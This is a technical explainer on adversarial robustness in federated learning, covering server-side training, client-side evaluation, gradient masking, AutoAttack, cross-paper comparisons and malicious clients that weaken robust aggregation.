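A server usually has far more computing power than its clients, and *DART* (Bekdache and Shanbhag, 2025) uses that power so that clients don't have to do any robust training. It addresses common corruptions such as blur, noise and frost, not adversarial examples. Corruptions occur regardless of the model, but an attacker searches for the change that does the most damage, so high accuracy on blurred photographs is not evidence of robustness to PGD.

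Clients in DART train as usual on clean private images. Every 200 rounds, the server takes the averaged model and makes two copies, a fixed teacher and a student:

1. The server takes an unlabelled public image and makes two altered versions of it.
2. It trains the student to give similar predictions for all three.
3. It also trains the student to match the teacher's prediction on the unaltered image, so that the student keeps what clients have taught the model.
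4. It sends the student to clients as the new global model.

With 100 clients holding nearly IID CIFAR-10 data and CIFAR-100 as the public dataset, DART raised FedAvg's accuracy on corrupted images from 70.5% to 77.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 90.3% to 89.2%. When clients did the robust training with AugMix, which trains on randomly altered images, accuracy on corrupted images was 82.5%, but each client took 2.6 times as long.

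The benefit shrinks as clients' data diverge, and a weak averaged model also makes a poor teacher. Under the most severe label skew that Bekdache and Shanbhag tested, mean accuracy on a second set of corruptions was lower with DART for three of the four federated methods, although they say that DART consistently improves robustness. For FedAvg, it fell from 36.0% to 31.2%. The results varied so much between runs that the falls may be due to chance, but they give no sign of a benefit.

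A server could try the same arrangement against adversarial examples by replacing the altered images with PGD attacks on public images. It could then make any number of adversarial passes without using the clients' turns. Nobody appears to have tested this in DART. Clients would still train on clean images between the server's sessions, which could reduce robustness each time, so the server would probably have to finish with an adversarial session and send out that model unchanged.

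## Checking the trained model's robustness

After federated adversarial training, the server may have no images on which to test the model. It can test on public data if that data is similar enough to the clients' data. To measure robustness on the clients' own data, the clients have to run adversarial attacks on the model themselves.

### Testing on held-out clients

1. Before training, the server sets some clients aside at random and never trains on them. It uses one group for choosing settings and deciding when to stop, and keeps another for a single final test.
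2. The training clients also hold back some of their examples.
3. After training, the server sends the test clients the model, the attack program and ε. Preprocessing is part of the model, which avoids unit errors in ε.
4. Each client classifies its clean images and attacks the ones the model got right. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly after every attack and every restart (a repeat from a new random starting point).
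5. The client returns the number of images tested, the number correct when clean and the number robust. It also marks which of ten bands its robust accuracy falls into. Secure aggregation adds up the replies, so the server sees only totals.

Testing on held-back examples shows how well the model serves clients that helped train it, while testing on held-out clients shows how well it will serve new ones. Accuracy on training examples is a poor substitute for either test. For five SVHN clients under plain federated adversarial training, Zhu and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 79% to 88% on the clients' training images but 62% to 73% on held-back ones. The third client's accuracy was nearly seven points higher than the fifth's on training images but two points lower on held-back images.

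If five hospitals have equal amounts of data, holding one out for testing removes a fifth of the training data. A small federation may therefore have to test on examples held back from the hospitals it trains on, and those results are weak evidence of how robust the model would be at a sixth hospital.

The mean can also hide clients with low robust accuracy. Zizzo and colleagues weighted each client's accuracy by its number of test images. If one client has 900 images at 40% robust accuracy and another has 100 at 10%, the weighted mean is 37%, but the unweighted mean is 25%. The bands in step 5 let the server report how many clients fall below 10%, which neither mean would show. On FE-MNIST, clients with lower clean accuracy also tended to have lower robust accuracy.

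### How precise a small test is

If a fraction p of n independently drawn images is robust, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{200}} \approx 0.034$$

for 200 images at 35% robust accuracy. That is 3.4 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 28% to 42%. Many of the gains that federated papers report are smaller than this. Cutting the standard error to half a point would take 9,100 images.

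Images from the same client are not independent, because some clients are harder than others. With m clients, n images on each, and a standard deviation σ between the clients' true accuracies, the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{p(1-p)-\sigma^2}{mn}}$$

Kim, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured a standard deviation of 11 points between clients on CIFAR-10. With a between-client standard deviation of 10 points, a test on 200 images has a standard error of 3.4 points if the images come from 200 clients, 4.6 points if they come from ten and 7.8 points if they come from two. Testing a few images from each of many clients is therefore better than testing many images from each of a few clients.

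Small client samples also exaggerate the spread in accuracy across clients. A client with 20 test images and 35% accuracy has a standard error of nearly 11 points. If the observed standard deviation across such clients is 15 points, the true standard deviation is about 10.5 points.

### Why the strength of the attack matters

A better attack may succeed where the test attack failed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. When Zizzo and colleagues attacked their FE-MNIST models with 100 PGD steps and 40 restarts, robust accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points. Their best federated model had scored 33.69%, so it would probably score between 14% and 24% under this stronger attack. The drop was larger than they expected, and they had not found the cause.

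The number of steps alone is a poor guide to an attack's strength. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size usually stops making progress after a few iterations. An attack's strength also depends on the loss it maximizes. Across 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the best PGD variant reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and to about 50.5% with either of two losses that compare logits directly.

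### How gradient masking hides weakness

PGD needs a useful gradient. Gradient masking means that the gradient is close to zero or points the wrong way although harmful changes exist nearby. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image x is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where z_i is the logit for class i, p_i is the probability the model gives that class, and y is the correct class. If the model is extremely confident, p_y is almost 1, every other p_i is almost 0, and the whole expression vanishes.

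Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a logit 2 higher than the other. The wrong class then has a probability of about 0.12, and PGD has a gradient to follow. Multiplying both logits by 100 changes none of the model's answers, but the gap becomes 200 and the wrong class's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then gets no gradient and leaves the image where it started, so the test records the image as robust.

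Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack can expose this problem. Croce and Hein also propose a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits:

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays the same. The loss needs at least three classes.

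### What AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack combines four attacks that fail in different ways:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which halves its own step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far;
- Auto-PGD with a version of the scale-free loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, again for nine classes;
- Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and so does not depend on gradients.

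Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack doesn't need tuning for each model, which removes one way of accidentally overestimating robustness.

The choice of attack can also change which method looks best. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Chen and colleagues, the baseline that gives more weight to examples near the decision boundary beat plain federated adversarial training under PGD-20 (27.20% to 26.74%) but lost to it under AutoAttack (21.96% to 22.47%).

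Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test, and stronger attacks exist for some models. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench therefore lists each model's best known robust accuracy beside its AutoAttack score.

AutoAttack requires far more computation from a federation than PGD-20 does. On a CIFAR-10 image that survives all its attacks, it runs 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 further queries, compared with 20 steps for PGD-20. The server can reduce the work by having all test clients run PGD-20, then running AutoAttack on a random sample of the surviving images, on the devices that hold them. If 35% of images survive PGD-20 and AutoAttack breaks a fifth of the sample, the estimated robust accuracy is 0.35 × 0.8, or 28%. Sampling only from fast phones could bias this estimate, since their images may be easier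 to classify.

### What a report should state

A robust accuracy figure means little without the following:

- the norm, ε and its units, including the range of the raw input;
- each attack's loss, number of steps, step size and restarts;
- how the data differ between clients, with any skew parameter;
- the number of clients, how many train per round, the number of rounds and the local epochs;
- the network, and the rule for choosing which round's model to test;
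- the number of test clients and images, with the spread across clients beside the mean.

The choice of round made a difference of up to 13 points in the CIFAR-10 runs by Zhu and colleagues. Picking the best round by its test results makes the reported figure too high, so step 1 sets aside a separate group of clients for that decision.

### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked

Three papers report robust accuracies of about 27%, 33% and 36% for plain federated adversarial training on non-IID CIFAR-10. All three used ten-step PGD at 8/255 for training, with five clients that joined every round.

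| | Chen and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy under PGD | 26.74% | 32.56% | 36% |
| PGD steps in the test | 20 | 20 | 10 (the only setting given) |
| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | 22.47% | 29.17% | Not reported |
| Clean accuracy | 46.96% | 58.13% | 67% |
| Network | Small convolutional network | Network-in-Network | Network-in-Network |
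| Data split | Dirichlet, β = 0.1 | 92% of two classes, 2% of the rest | 92% of two classes, 2% of the rest |
| Rounds × local epochs | 150 × 1 | 100 × 10 | About 800 × 1 |

The network could account for the whole gap between 27% and 33%, since switching to VGG-8 raised Chen and colleagues' plain training result from 26.50% to 34.89%. The data split also matters, as their plain training reached 42.16% with IID data. Under the 92% and 2% split, every client has 100 images of each of its rare classes, while some clients in the Dirichlet split have no images of some classes.

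The gap between 33% and 36% is harder to explain, since the network and split are the same. The number of local epochs seems to explain little of it, because Zhu and colleagues reached only 33.18% when they cut that number from ten to one. The much longer run and the shorter test attack are more likely reasons, but no experiment separates their effects.

All three papers use the same number of clients, but differences in that number would distort other comparisons. Shah and colleagues got 39.5% with two clients and 36% with five, using plain training with one local epoch. Chen and colleagues got 18.19% with 20 clients. More recent work has no common set-up either. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, for example, uses five or ten clients with one, three or five local epochs.

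Reported robustness can differ even between tables in the same paper. Chen and colleagues report results for CalFAT at β = 0.05 in two tables. Clean and PGD-20 accuracy are almost identical in both, but AutoAttack accuracy is 25.66% in one and 20.35% in the other. The lower figure is more plausible because the table with the higher one also lists 23.55% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, and accuracy under AutoAttack should normally be no higher than that. Hossain and colleagues compared FAML with the higher figure. If they had used the lower one, FAML's lead on CIFAR-10 would have been about six points instead of less than one.

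The safest way to compare two methods is to rerun both on the same data split, network and test images. If that isn't possible, a reader can compare the gain over plain training that each method achieves in its own paper, although this gain may also depend on the set-up.

### Attacks between clients' models

If every client uses the same global model, a white-box test already covers an attack by one client on another. Federations with personalised models need a separate test, because the attacker's model differs from the victim's, and the size of the difference varies between pairs of clients.

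Xiong and colleagues examined what makes such attacks transfer. They derived a limit on the difference between the attacker's loss and the victim's on the same adversarial image, which depends on how much the two clients' class frequencies differ. The printed formula adds up signed differences, which always cancel to zero, so they presumably meant absolute differences. Their experiments used absolute differences, and the results support the general idea. Attacks succeeded less often as the two models' weights moved apart. The difference in loss grew as the class mixes diverged, with rank correlations of just over 0.4 and 0.5 on the two datasets.

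A client is therefore most exposed to other clients with similar data, such as a hospital that treats the same kinds of patients. But the correlations are moderate, and differences in data did not protect the undefended models.

With federated adversarial training, VGG-11 kept 45% to 49% accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10, compared with 78% to 84% on IID data. If unlike data only made attacks transfer less well, accuracy should have risen, so the defended models were probably less robust to begin with. However, the non-IID runs also used three local epochs instead of one.

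Xiong and colleagues' defence adds a learned filter that splits each image into components and reduces the weight of those that attacks exploit. On non-IID CIFAR-10, the defence raised accuracy under attack by about five points for VGG-11 and eight to nine for a larger network. The gain on non-IID SVHN was one to three points. They tested only transferred attacks, so it is unclear whether the filter removes the weakness or masks the gradient.

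Testing each client separately against attacks from every other client would show which attackers it is vulnerable to. In a federation of five hospitals, there are 20 pairs of attacker and victim. Suppose a hospital's model keeps 80% accuracy against attacks from three of the others and 30% against attacks from the fourth, whose patients are similar to its own. The average is 67.5%, but the relevant figure for that hospital is 30%. Each hospital can craft its attacks on public images so that no patient data leave the site. The server should not share these images with the other hospitals, because they are working attacks.

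### When some clients are dishonest

Malicious clients can also weaken the shared model during training. Robust aggregation rules are meant to limit this by ignoring unusual updates. Krum keeps the single update closest to its neighbours. For each weight, trimmed mean averages only the values nearest the median. Bulyan uses Krum to select a set of updates and then applies trimmed mean to them.

Zizzo and colleagues combined each rule with adversarial training in their federation of 51 clients, using as many malicious clients as that rule is designed to withstand.

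| Rule | Malicious clients | MNIST, all honest | MNIST, under attack | Fashion-MNIST, all honest | Fashion-MNIST, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 24 | 92.82% | 46.20% | 69.07% | 50.54% |
| Bulyan | 12 | 92.71% | 79.01% | 69.97% | 60.09% |
| Krum, standard PGD test | 24 | 81.82% | 81.99% | 70.02% | 67.41% |
| Krum, test with rescaled logits | 24 | Not reported | 0.29% | Not reported | 4.19% |

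With honest clients, trimmed mean and Bulyan lost almost no robustness compared with plain averaging, which scored 90.92% and 69.41% on the two datasets. Krum lost nine points on MNIST. Under attack, Krum appeared to be the best rule on both datasets because the malicious clients had led it to accept a model with masked gradients. On MNIST, that model scored practically the same as the honest one on the standard test, but a better test showed that it had almost no robustness. One visible sign of the problem was a drop in clean accuracy from 97.41% to 88.42%.

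Zizzo and colleagues conclude that only Bulyan offered meaningful protection, but their comparison favours Bulyan, which faced half as many malicious clients as trimmed mean. The figures for both are from the round with the highest robust accuracy, and on MNIST trimmed mean's robustness dropped quickly afterwards.

Kim and colleagues (largely the same group that had studied attacks between clients) later found that clients can undo a model's robustness without lowering its clean accuracy. In their experiments, one malicious client reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.7% to 0.4%. Clean accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, so checking it alone would not have revealed the attack.

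Trimmed mean stopped a single-round attack, keeping robust accuracy at 42.3%, but a sustained attack by five of the 40 clients reduced it to 1.1%. Taking the median of each weight worked much better, but Kim and colleagues warn that this rule exposes individual clients' updates. A compromise that used the median for five of the network's 21 layers left robust accuracy at 7.8% under the same sustained attack.

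Trimmed mean and the median can also discard updates from honest clients. When only 15 of the 40 clients could generate adversarial examples, models trained with these rules lost 14% and 20% of their robustness, respectively, compared with a federation that spread the same number of examples evenly. The updates from those 15 clients presumably looked like outliers.

A server can catch a sudden loss of robustness by attacking the model on its validation clients every few rounds, and it can keep earlier models to return to. Test clients may also lie. If a tenth of them report 100% accuracy under attack when the true figure is 35%, the mean rises to 41.5%. The server can also run its own test on public images, which no client can falsify.

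### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is higher under PGD than under FGSM or on clean images | A faulty attack, or random noise added to the test images |
| More steps or restarts keep lowering robust accuracy | The test attack is too weak |
| Robust accuracy collapses when the tester rescales the logits or changes the loss | Gradient masking |
| Square Attack breaks many images that PGD could not | Gradient masking, or a badly chosen PGD step size |
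| Accuracy stays well above guessing at an ε of half the pixel range | A faulty attack, masking or a unit error in ε |
| Accuracy is high under FGSM and near zero under PGD | Catastrophic overfitting |
| Robust accuracy drops suddenly while clean accuracy holds or rises | Catastrophic overfitting, malicious clients, or fewer clients training adversarially |
| Robust accuracy peaks and then declines slowly | Robust overfitting or client drift |
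| Training clients score far above held-out clients | Overfitting to the training clients, or held-out clients with different data |
| The mean is good but some clients are near zero | Rare classes, unusual images or wrong preprocessing on those clients |
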